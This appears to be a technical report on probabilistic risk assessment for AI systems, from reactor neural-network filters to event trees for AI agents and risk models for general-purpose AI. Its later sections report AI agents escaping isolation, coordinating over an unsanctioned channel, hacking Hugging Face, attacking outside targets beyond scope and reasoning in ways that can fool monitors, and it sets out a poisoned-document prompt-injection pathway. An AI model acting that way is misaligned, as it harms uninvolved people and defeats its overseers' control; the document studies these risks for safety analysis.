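Q is the network's success rate on its training data, and K measures how close each example is to the new case. It equals 1 for an identical example and falls towards 0 with distance. If the cases differ in only one measurement, the default version is

K = 0.2^(2d/L)

where d is the difference and L is a length that the engineer chooses. If L is 20°C, an example 2°C away has a K of 0.72, and one 10°C away has a K of 0.2.

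The comparison includes the network's output as well as its inputs. Suppose the network receives a coolant temperature and flow rate that are common in the training data, but predicts a fuel temperature that never occurred near those conditions. The score will be close to zero, so the control system can reject the prediction and switch to a conventional method.

Shorthill and colleagues tested DARE on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor. A network estimated the highest temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators generally cannot measure, from the total coolant flow and the coolant temperature above the core. In each simulated accident, one of the two coolant pumps slowed down and the other sped up to compensate. The researchers trained the network on 125 such accidents and tested it on three more sets of 255 each, with 2,000 predictions per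 accident. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature. DARE used three nearby examples and accepted scores of at least 0.5.

| Test accidents | Wrong predictions before filtering | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 16% | None | 11% |
| Hotter | 21% | None | 60% |
| Colder | 24% | None | 46% |

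The last column gives the share of all correct predictions. Shorthill and colleagues put it at 68 per cent for the hotter accidents, but they count rejected wrong predictions as correct.

In these tests, a high score was strong evidence that a prediction was correct, but a low score was much weaker evidence that it was wrong. In the hotter accidents, about 69 per cent of the predictions rejected for low scores were correct. Shorthill and colleagues defend rejecting them because nobody could tell from the training data whether the network had been right by coincidence. That is reasonable for a safety system, but a low score often reflects a lack of similar training examples rather than an error.

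The absence of accepted errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 510,000 predictions in the first test set come from only 255 accidents, and successive predictions within an accident are nearly the same. If we count each accident as one trial, the 3/n bound puts an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent on the chance of accepting an error during a similar accident. The result also depended on the settings. With the lengths that worked best on the training data, 26.8 and 22.8 instead of 20, DARE accepted wrong predictions in the first test set. The researchers report about 500 of them, although their reported error rate of 0.02 would mean about 8,000.

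DARE also helped when a sensor gradually became inaccurate. The researchers made the coolant temperature reading drift upward by 0.1°C per second during one accident. DARE rejected all 1,310 wrong predictions, but also 376 of the 691 correct ones.

A fault tree requires a failure probability, and the score is not one. Shorthill and colleagues tried treating 1 minus the score as the chance of failure at each prediction. With an average score of 0.95, their formula gives the network less than a 1 per cent chance of making 100 predictions without an error. Yet all of the more than 380,000 predictions that DARE accepted in the first test set were correct. Shorthill and colleagues call their definition of reliability incomplete and recommend using the score to check predictions during operation.

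An analyst could still include the filter in a fault tree by estimating two other quantities:

P(failure) = P(accepted and wrong) + P(rejected) × P(backup fails, given a rejection)

In the hotter accidents, DARE rejected 68 per cent of predictions. If the backup failed 1 time in 1,000 in those conditions, the second term would be about 0.0007 (0.68 × 0.001). The backup would have to take over for most predictions in these accidents, so its failure rate in ordinary conditions might be misleading.

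The test network had only two inputs, which made it fairly easy to find similar training examples. Shorthill and colleagues left models with many inputs for future work. They also expect the method to reject too many good predictions from networks that learn physical laws and can therefore work well outside their training data.

### What the British regulator would need to see

ONR, the British regulator, requires plant operators to understand what their safety systems can and cannot do. A 2021 study advising ONR on AI found that ONR's safety principles were sound but that its detailed guidance would need interpretation and further justification before anyone could apply it to machine learning. The study is not a statement of ONR policy.

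The advisers distinguished between understanding why a system acted as it did and predicting what it will do. They considered neither feasible for most commercial AI products at the time. They did not think this ruled out every opaque system, because an operator could use one in the plant and still meet ONR's requirement to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and evaluate work that it buys from others.

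ONR expects two kinds of evidence for safety software. The developer must show that it followed excellent production practices, and independent assessors must check the finished product. For machine learning, the advisers found it hard to say what good practice would prove, because the relevant standards were new. It was also unclear how an assessor could do the "complete" checking that ONR asks for on a system with so many possible inputs. The advisers added that, even for conventional software, little theory connects the results of these checks to a particular failure probability.

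### When AI in process control needs a safety analysis

*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that analysts should first ask whether the AI is part of the control loop. Bye defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the plant's state in real time, including the human operators. He works at the Halden project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, and his paper is an opinion piece without new experiments.

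In Bye's first example, from the chemical industry, a learned controller kept the level of a tank steady after engineers could not use a conventional one. He thinks a nuclear plant might accept such a controller if its inputs and outputs were limited enough to test thoroughly and a conventional safety system could handle its failures. The plant's safety claim could then rest on the conventional system. He does not think emergency shutdown systems are ready for AI.

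A language model that helps operators diagnose a fault is also part of the control loop, because they may act on its advice. Bye contrasts a model that answers correctly 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. Engineers who use AI to plan maintenance or search old event reports have more time to check its answers, so he expects fewer regulatory requirements for these uses. But bad maintenance can leave a hidden fault in the plant, and a search tool becomes part of the control loop if it starts giving operators live advice.

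A learned controller can affect the risk of core damage even when it has a reliable backup. If the controller's mistakes made transients 10 per cent more frequent in Zhang and colleagues' reactor, the core damage frequency from transients would also rise by 10 per cent, from 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, even if the trip system worked exactly as the model assumes. However, the evidence for such a controller would be much easier to collect. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more than one transient every ten years on average, operators would need about 30 plant-years without a transient caused by the controller, which they could collect in one year at 30 similar plants.

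According to Bye, nuclear plants already use machine learning to monitor the condition of equipment, outside the control loop. He does not identify any operating plant whose licensed risk model contains a learned component, and the Idaho researchers tested theirs only on a simulated reactor, so it remains unclear whether any such plant exists.

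## Event sequences when the AI chooses its own actions

The shuttle's detector only reports what the camera shows, whereas a driving policy decides when to brake or steer. An AI agent (a language model that carries out a task by running programs, looking things up and sending messages) may make thousands of decisions in one job. An analyst drawing an event tree must set the branches before the job starts, but many of an agent's later branches depend on what it did earlier.

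### How the AI's choices change the tree

The shuttle's event tree starts with pedestrians entering the shuttle's path 10 times a year, as if its driving had no effect on that number. Suppose a new driving policy gives way so reliably that people stop looking before they cross, and they now enter its path 30 times a year. The collision frequency triples to 0.0003 a year, although the detector and the radar brake work as well as before. The policy can also create a new initiating event. If the shuttle swerves around a pedestrian into the cycle lane, a cyclist may have no room to stop, and the original tree has no branch for that event.

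If an analyst adds a branch for swerving, driving records may give that branch a misleading probability because the policy chooses when to swerve. Suppose 10 per cent of encounters are hard. The policy swerves in 90 per cent of the hard encounters and 10 per cent of the easy ones, and brakes in the rest. The table shows how often each action ends in a collision.

| Action | Hard encounters | Easy encounters | All recorded cases |
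|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2% | 0.1% | 1.05% |
| Brake | 4% | 0.2% | 0.25% |

In the records as a whole, swerving appears four times as dangerous as braking, yet it is half as dangerous in both kinds of encounter. D'Souza and Cheng (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning for Risk Informed Decision Making in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, give the standard correction:

P(collision | do(swerve)) = Σ P(collision | swerve, z) × P(z), summed over kinds of encounter z

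The "do" means that someone imposes the action in every encounter instead of letting the policy choose. The corrected figures are 0.29 per cent for swerving and 0.58 per cent for braking. D'Souza and Cheng apply the idea to a simulated pump, where harsh operating conditions make both the pump and the whole system more likely to fail. The correction works only if the analyst has recorded everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which is difficult when nobody knows what the policy responds to.

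The number of possible sequences is also a problem. An agent that chooses among five actions at each of 20 steps can produce 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. Analysts can group most of them, as they group pipe breaks of different sizes, but they have to know which differences matter. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can generate failure paths that standard event sequence diagrams do not contain.

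### Repeating a small risk

If an agent has a probability p of taking a harmful action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.0001, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the total at 1 per cent over 10,000 steps, p has to be about one in a million. By the 3/n rule, showing that would take about 3 million independent steps without a harmful action.

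The steps of a real job are unlikely to be independent, since the same instructions, obstacles and earlier decisions affect many of them. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs of 100 steps each, and harmful actions average one in 10,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action would be 63 per cent. If harmful actions instead come in bursts of ten within a single job, only 1 job in 1,000 contains any, and the chance falls to 9.5 per cent. The expected number of harmful actions is one in both cases, but with bursts an operator would usually see none and occasionally see ten in one job.

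In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, models acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. CyberScoop reports 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and that researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours. Part of the clustering may therefore reflect a difference between models, but an analyst would still be wrong to treat the actions as 19 separate accidents.

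The probability can also rise during a job, for example after an agent has tried every permitted route without success. An average that includes earlier steps then understates the danger of a task that the agent cannot complete.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and data. They had inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test tasks. The incident report by OpenAI begins the sequence two months earlier:

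- On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not intended to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get around the block and failed.
- From 13 May, agents found notes that others had left on a shared internal service, and the notes grew into a message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
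- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the service offline. It then restricted what agents could do with it, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 and 9 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages and a new route to the internet.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, and the next day it linked the activity to Hugging Face and began to contain it.

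A careful analyst could have drawn part of this event tree in April, with "agent tries to reach the internet" as the initiating event and branches for the network controls, the alarm, and the staff who respond to it. The analyst could easily have left out the message board, because OpenAI had placed each agent in a separate environment and a separate tree for each agent would have seemed reasonable. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, worked on the investigation with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

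Communication between agents can greatly increase the expected number that escape, even if it doesn't change the chance that at least one does. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work alone, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and the expected number outside is 0.1. If the first to succeed tells all the others and they follow, the chance of any escape is still 9.5 per cent, but the expected number outside is 95. A tree for one agent would give the right frequency for the first escape but badly underestimate how many agents followed.

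The incident is a poor guide to how often such events happen in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards that its products have, and most of the activity came from an internal prototype model that the company did not intend to release.

### Letting a simulator generate the branches

Dynamic PRA addresses part of the problem by adding time to the calculation. D'Souza and Cheng describe conventional PRA as static because experts fix the trees and the dependencies in advance, and each component either works or has failed. In a dynamic PRA, a simulator works out how the situation develops, and the tree grows as the simulation runs. The usual procedure, a dynamic event tree, goes as follows:

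1. Start the simulator at an initiating event with a known frequency.
2. Run it until something uncertain happens, such as a demand on a valve or a decision by an operator.
3. Save the state of the system and make one copy for each possible outcome. Multiply the frequency of the sequence so far by the probability of each outcome.
4. Continue every copy to its next uncertain event and repeat. Drop any copy whose frequency falls below a chosen limit.
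5. Stop each copy when it reaches an accident, a safe state or a time limit. Add up the frequencies of the copies that end the same way.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 16 metres ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling at 8 metres a second and needs 8 metres to stop. The detector checks the road every half-second, at distances of 16, 12 and 8 metres, so it has three chances to see her in time. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of missing her and the checks are independent, the probability of missing her all three times is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, the figure in the original tree. But whatever hid her at the first check may still hide her at the second. If the chance of a miss rises to 30 per cent after one miss and 50 per cent after two, the probability is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, fifteen times as high.

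The simulator can also calculate the effect of a late detection. If the detector first registers her at 4 metres, the shuttle brakes and hits her at about 5.7 metres a second instead of 8. If the driving policy then steers away, the simulator moves the shuttle into the cycle lane and continues from there. The simulator generates that branch without the analyst having thought of it, although the analyst must have included cyclists in the simulation.

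Computing time grows very quickly with the number of branching points. With two outcomes at each of 20 points, there are 1,048,576 sequences, which would take one computer about two years at a minute each. Dropping improbable branches saves most of this work, but their probabilities can add up. A million dropped branches, each with a probability of one in a billion, have a total probability of 0.001, so analysts should keep a running sum of the probabilities they discard. They can instead sample sequences at random, or use subset simulation to concentrate on those that come close to an accident.

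One published application to an autonomous vehicle, *Identification of Risk Significant Automotive Scenarios Under Hardware Failures* (Hejase, Kurt and colleagues, 2018), works backwards from a collision between a car whose electronic brakes could fail and a stationary vehicle. It divides the system's possible states into cells and traces which earlier cells could lead to the collision, and with what probability. The uncertainty in that study came from hardware, for which an engineer can reasonably supply failure probabilities. For a learned driving policy, an analyst would run the policy itself in the simulator instead of guessing its choices. This works as long as the simulated road is realistic enough for the policy to choose as it would on a real one.

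For a language model agent, the simulator also has to imitate websites, programs and other people. AISI has used a second language model for this.

### Measuring how often an agent exceeds its task

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models simulated cybersecurity challenges with a stated target. AISI wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In each scenario, earlier attempts at the challenge had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers counted how often a model tried to insert malicious code into software belonging to someone outside the exercise.

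GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. An event tree can use these rates, which come from counting runs, as branch probabilities. With roughly 500 runs, the sampling error for Astra would be about 4 percentage points either way if the runs were independent. The five runs of each scenario probably resemble each other, and if their correlation were 0.5, the error would be about 7 points. Even that error is far too small to explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

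Some runs ended while the model was stuck at an earlier stage, so Souly and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds for these scenarios. But AISI had turned off the safeguards OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, and Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were real. Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of the behaviour.

Astra acted against outside targets much less often after the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most trouble in early tests, the rate fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

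The models ranked in the opposite order on an evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and Astra 0 per cent. An analyst therefore can't assume that either model's rate holds in every setting. The analyst also needs to know the sample size behind a result of zero, since no failures in 300 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 1 per cent. Six days after publishing *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

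In the ten scenarios, Astra also asked the operator for permission to take a specific action at least once in 82 per cent of runs. Nobody was there to answer, and an automatic message told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. An event tree for a real deployment could branch here for a person who reads the request and refuses, but someone would have to test how often the model accepts the refusal.

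### Treating the AI as a human operator

Nuclear analysts include human error in their fault trees without knowing how a particular operator's mind works. They use human reliability analysis, which estimates the chance of an error from the kind of task and the conditions in which the person does it. An analyst might hope to treat an AI agent in the same way.

SPAR-H is one of the simpler methods. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues developed it at Idaho National Laboratory for the NRC and described it in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005). It starts with a nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a situation, or 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies this by eight factors. These are some of the values for three of them when the task is a diagnosis:

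| Factor | Unfavourable | Nominal | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available time | 10 (barely adequate) | 1 | 0.1 (extra time) |
| Stress | 2 (high) or 5 (extreme) | 1 | None |
| Experience and training | 10 (low) | 1 | 0.5 (high) |

Suppose the shuttle's remote supervisor has barely enough time to work out what is happening, is under high stress, and has normal training. Her error probability is

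0.01 × 10 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

For a poorly trained supervisor, the same multiplication gives 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which N is the nominal probability and F is the product of the factors:

P(error) = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 0.01 × 200 / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67

The answer depends on the analyst's judgement about each factor, so two analysts can reach different figures for the same supervisor.

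Another method, ATHEANA, which the NRC also sponsored, gives more attention to the situation. Its central idea is the error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions and influences on people that makes a mistake likely even for a competent crew. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling water because an instrument suggested that the reactor's cooling system was too full, when it was in fact losing water through a valve that had stuck open. The calculation adds up the contexts:

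P(unsafe action) = Σ P(context) × P(unsafe action given the context)

If an operator errs 1 time in 1,000 in ordinary conditions but 1 time in 2 in a context that arises on 1 demand in 100, the overall error probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006 per demand. The rare context accounts for about five sixths of the errors.

### What carries over to AI

Researchers have applied parts of human reliability analysis to automated systems. *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2020), by Ramos, Thieme and colleagues, breaks down the tasks of an autonomous ship and its onshore operators in parallel to find where each depends on the other. This can expose a bad handover between ship and operator, but it does not give an error rate for the ship's software. BAHAMAS, the Idaho method for nuclear software, produces probabilities,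 but it applies human reliability analysis to the programmers.

The error-forcing context seems the most useful idea to borrow. AISI's scenarios are contexts of this kind, with a hard task, a record of failure and an apparent way out, so its 29.2 per cent is the second factor in the formula. An operator still needs the first, which is how often these contexts arise. If 1 job in 1,000 put Astra in a comparable position, and no safeguard intervened, the operator could expect about three such actions in 10,000 jobs (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.292). If 1 job in 100 did, the figure would be 29. A company could estimate the first factor from its own records by counting how often agents meet tasks they cannot complete by permitted means.

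Multiplying factors is harder to justify. AISI's extra sentence reduced Astra's rate from 52 to 8 per cent, which an analyst could write as a factor of 0.16 for clear instructions. The lower rate is based on only four cases, so the true factor could easily be twice as large, and there is no evidence that it would hold for another model. SPAR-H can use one table for all operators because trained operators resemble each other and change slowly. The three OpenAI models scored 0, 6.3 and 29.2 per cent in one evaluation, so an analyst has no obvious nominal rate to start from.

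Analysts also learn about operators by asking them what they would do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that this method can fail badly with AI. They resumed the most serious sequence from AISI's July incident in a simulation, and added facts to the model's working notes indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. The more facts they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking at the same rate, and attacked in every sample even with 16 such additions. An explicit instruction in the notes not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

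The gap between what Mythos 5 said it would do and what it did was so large that its answers would have been nearly worthless for estimating a branch probability. People do not always act as they say they will either, like the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert. The model's reasoning was not a dependable guide to its actions either. Across the models, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about real harm, and Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. Such reasons can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, as Järviniemi and colleagues note, and Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed a similar case for this reason. When the same bad reasoning leads to both the action and the failure to catch it, an analyst can't multiply their separate probabilities.

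Human reliability analysis has a rule for errors that depend on each other. If a second person's probability of error would be p on its own, SPAR-H raises it to (1 + p)/2 when dependence on an earlier error is high, so 0.2 becomes 0.6. The rule was meant for a few people in one control room, but a company may run thousands of copies of a single model, and a context that forces an error in one copy may be present for many at once. The copies do not behave identically, though. Even in AISI's ten worst scenarios, about half of Astra's runs stayed within bounds. An analyst would have to run the same context many times to find out how often a second copy fails when the first has.

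## Risk models for general-purpose AI

The shuttle has one task, and its event tree ends with a collision. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no fixed task. The same model can explain a tax form, write a company's software, and help a criminal write a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving away a password), and it may do all three well. The email's harm occurs on someone else's computer, after an employee has typed in a password and the company's defences have failed to stop the intruder. A failure probability for the model covers little of this sequence. An analyst also needs to know how many criminals use the model, how often they attack, and how well their targets defend themselves.

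Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, treat scores on capability tests as inputs to a risk model, not as its result. They define risk modelling as scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, combined with risk estimation, which assigns a likelihood and a severity to each scenario. They find that most work on AI separates the two. Researchers who estimate without scenarios tend to put numbers on whatever is easiest to measure, and those who build scenarios without estimates can't tell which of two safeguards would prevent more harm.

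### Surveying a system one aspect at a time

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their framework, PRA for AI, to cover as many kinds of harm as possible. They accept less detail on each one because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors first record the version of the system, the access they have to it, its safeguards, and the period the assessment covers, such as one year or five. They then work through a list of the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

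- capabilities, such as planning or using software tools
- domain knowledge in subjects where it could enable harm, such as biology or cybersecurity
- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as the tools it can reach and the speed at which it runs
- impact domains, where the harm would occur, which cover individuals, society and the natural world

The published list has 61 aspects in ten groups, and more than half of the aspects are capabilities. For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis". They hold every other aspect constant, raise this one to the highest level the system could plausibly reach, and ask what new harms become possible. For the billing service from earlier sections, they might choose access to tools. The service currently explains refunds. If it could also issue them, a customer who got a wrong answer from it could receive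 a refund they weren't owed, even though the model had not changed. The analysis also works for impact domains. If people's usual sources of news became less reliable, false stories from an existing model could do more damage, even if the model gained no new capability.

Assessors consider competence-based hazards as well as ordinary failures, and more thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects. Ten groups make 45 pairs, which a team can work through, but 61 aspects make 1,830 pairs and 35,990 sets of three. Some harms require three aspects together, as in one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, where a system could plan a sophisticated attack only if it combined advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. They recommend looking for such combinations among known and imagined threats instead of checking every set, so combinations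 are covered less systematically than single aspects.

### Following a poisoned document

Assessors connect the system to a harm through a pathway, a chain of causal steps. They can trace it forward from a capability with an event tree or backward from a harm with a fault tree. For example, if they worked backward from the manipulation of a whole society, they would reach a system that can model people's psychology, and then the reasoning ability and knowledge of human behaviour that such modelling requires. Searching from both ends can find pathways that searching from one end would miss.

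Wisakanto and colleagues divide a pathway into six elements and illustrate them with a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning it looks up stored documents before answering a question.

| Element | In the example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The system manages its own data and takes in outside documents |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker supplies a document containing false data or hidden instructions |
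| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and adds it to its store |
| Propagation | During a routine query, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions |
| Hazard next to the harm | It forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security, where the harm is a breach of confidentiality |

The framework lists 26 types of propagation, called operators, to help assessors think of ways harm could spread or grow. One is accumulation, in which many small harms add up. Another is correlation, in which many copies of a system do the same thing. For instance, if a hundred companies loaded the same poisoned document, one attacker could cause a hundred breaches.

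To estimate the likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps, each on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that for the billing service they estimate a 10 per cent chance that someone supplies a poisoned document within a year, a 50 per cent chance that the service stores it, a 20 per cent chance that it later follows the instructions, and a 30 per cent chance that customers' data then reach the attacker:

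0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003

Test results can support the probability estimates for individual steps in a pathway. If a red team gets past a safety filter in 30 per cent of its attempts, the assessor records this as partial evidence and judges how closely the test resembled the step. No such test measures the probability that anyone will try the attack, so the assessor relies on judgement to estimate it.

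### Bands, maximums and the report card

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range, rather than give an exact figure. The estimate of 0.003 falls in the level from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the true probabilities of all four steps were twice the estimates, the product would be 0.048, one level higher, and if they were all half the estimates, it would be about 0.0002, one level lower. The scale has an odd gap between its two lowest levels, from 1 in 100 million down to 1 in a trillion.

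There are six levels of severity, which the framework defines by deaths, economic damage, lost jobs and several other measures. These are the levels for deaths:

| Level | Deaths | Reference example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 20 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 to 700 | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 to 40,000 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | The Iraq War |
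| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | Over 500 million | A third world war |

The boundaries are rounded products of Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on), so each level is wider than the one before. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because they expect harms from AI to cascade from local incidents to global ones.

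A spreadsheet then converts each pair of levels into a single risk level from 0 to 9, which loses a lot of information. A scenario with "devastating" severity and a likelihood between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 could have an expected toll from 4 deaths (40,000 ÷ 10,000) to 3,500 (3.5 million ÷ 1,000). A safeguard that reduced the scenario's probability from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 9,000 would prevent most of the expected deaths but leave the risk level unchanged.

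The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also sorts the results into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let many minor scenarios hide a severe one. When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the highest remaining estimate goes on the card.

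A conventional PRA instead adds the frequencies of all the sequences that end the same way. If an assessment found 100 independent scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe outcome, the chance of at least one would be 9.5 per cent, but the card would still show the level for 1 in 1,000. Only a separate grid, which counts the scenarios in each combination of levels, would show that there were 100. Taking the highest estimate also means that a team of ten will usually report more risk than a team of two with the same range of opinions. A company comparing two systems should therefore use teams of similar size.

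Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to distinguish between very low probabilities, that the examples in the workbook may narrow assessors' thinking, and that another team might not reproduce the results. An assessment also takes time and specialists, and it may require access that developers refuse to give. Risk experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks down scenarios, but they wanted assessors to practise estimating probabilities first. In 2025 the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and Wisakanto and colleagues were still planning full case studies.

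### Calculating the damage from an attack

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cover fewer harms and calculate more about each one. They also work at SaferAI, and they want to be able to state, for example, the probability that cyberattacks will cause more than a given amount of damage in a year. They do not claim that their method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market. It has six steps:

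1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and means of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the probability of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage from a successful one.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that provide evidence of how much an AI model would help.
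5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The second step gives the formula

annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k × damage per success

where p₁ to p_k are the probabilities of success at each stage, given success at the stages before it. This is an event tree with a single harmful branch, and the initiating event is a criminal's decision to attack. The following invented figures show how it works for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment:

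| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Group gets into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Group spreads through it undetected | 25% | 30% |
| Group locks the files | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
| Annual damage | $20 million | $54 million |

AI multiplies the damage by 2.7, because groups attack 1.5 times as often and each attack is 1.8 times as likely to succeed. The table also helps analysts choose safeguards. Backups that halved the chance of the final stage would save $27 million a year, while a filter that cut the number of attacks back to 20 per group would save $18 million.

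SaferAI has applied the method to real types of cyberattack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, summarises the results. The SaferAI researchers took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and used two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled. In some scenarios it gave attackers new abilities, while in others it let them attack more often or with less skill. These results come from a model that combines estimates, so they reflect what the estimators expect rather than a count of attacks.

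Researchers have also measured AI's help to attackers as a reduction in cost. Murray and colleagues cite a study by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which attackers used AI. They looked for stages that consume at least a tenth of an attack's resources and estimated how much AI reduces the cost of each. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they expect this measure to work for more kinds of harm, including those in which money is not the main obstacle.

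### Collecting and combining expert estimates

Few of the factors in these models have a reliable record, so Murray and colleagues use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. In their procedure, experts first make estimates separately, then discuss their differences and revise the estimates. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. Analysts turn the ranges into probability distributions and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If 300 of 10,000 runs produce more than $1 billion of damage, the estimated probability of exceeding $1 billion is 3 per cent.

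The method for combining experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If one expert puts the chance of success at some stage at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.001, the arithmetic mean is about 0.05, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.01. Wisakanto and colleagues' rule would take 0.1 if the first expert still defended it after the discussion. Either mean also hides the experts' hundredfold disagreement, so readers need to see the individual estimates.

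Errors in different factors may also be related. Suppose experts are 90 per cent confident that each of the six factors in the "with AI" column is within a factor of two of its stated value, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out, and the 90 per cent range for annual damage runs from about $10 million to $295 million. If the six errors always rise and fall together, it runs from about $0.8 million to $3.5 billion. The experts' estimates for each factor are the same in both cases, but the probability of more than $1 billion of damage rises from 0.2 per cent to 12 per cent.

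The truth probably lies between these extremes. Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be correlated, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, but they report that most current risk models assume independence. The number of pairs grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten, so estimating every correlation soon becomes impractical, which is one reason to keep a risk model small.

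Benchmark scores add another uncertain step. They can show that a model has a capability, but not how often people will use it or against whom. Workshop participants worried that developers might tune models to the benchmarks and that models might recognise a test. They also pointed out that models are reaching the maximum score on many benchmarks. Once two models score close to 100 per cent, an expert can't tell from the scores which of them would help an attacker more.

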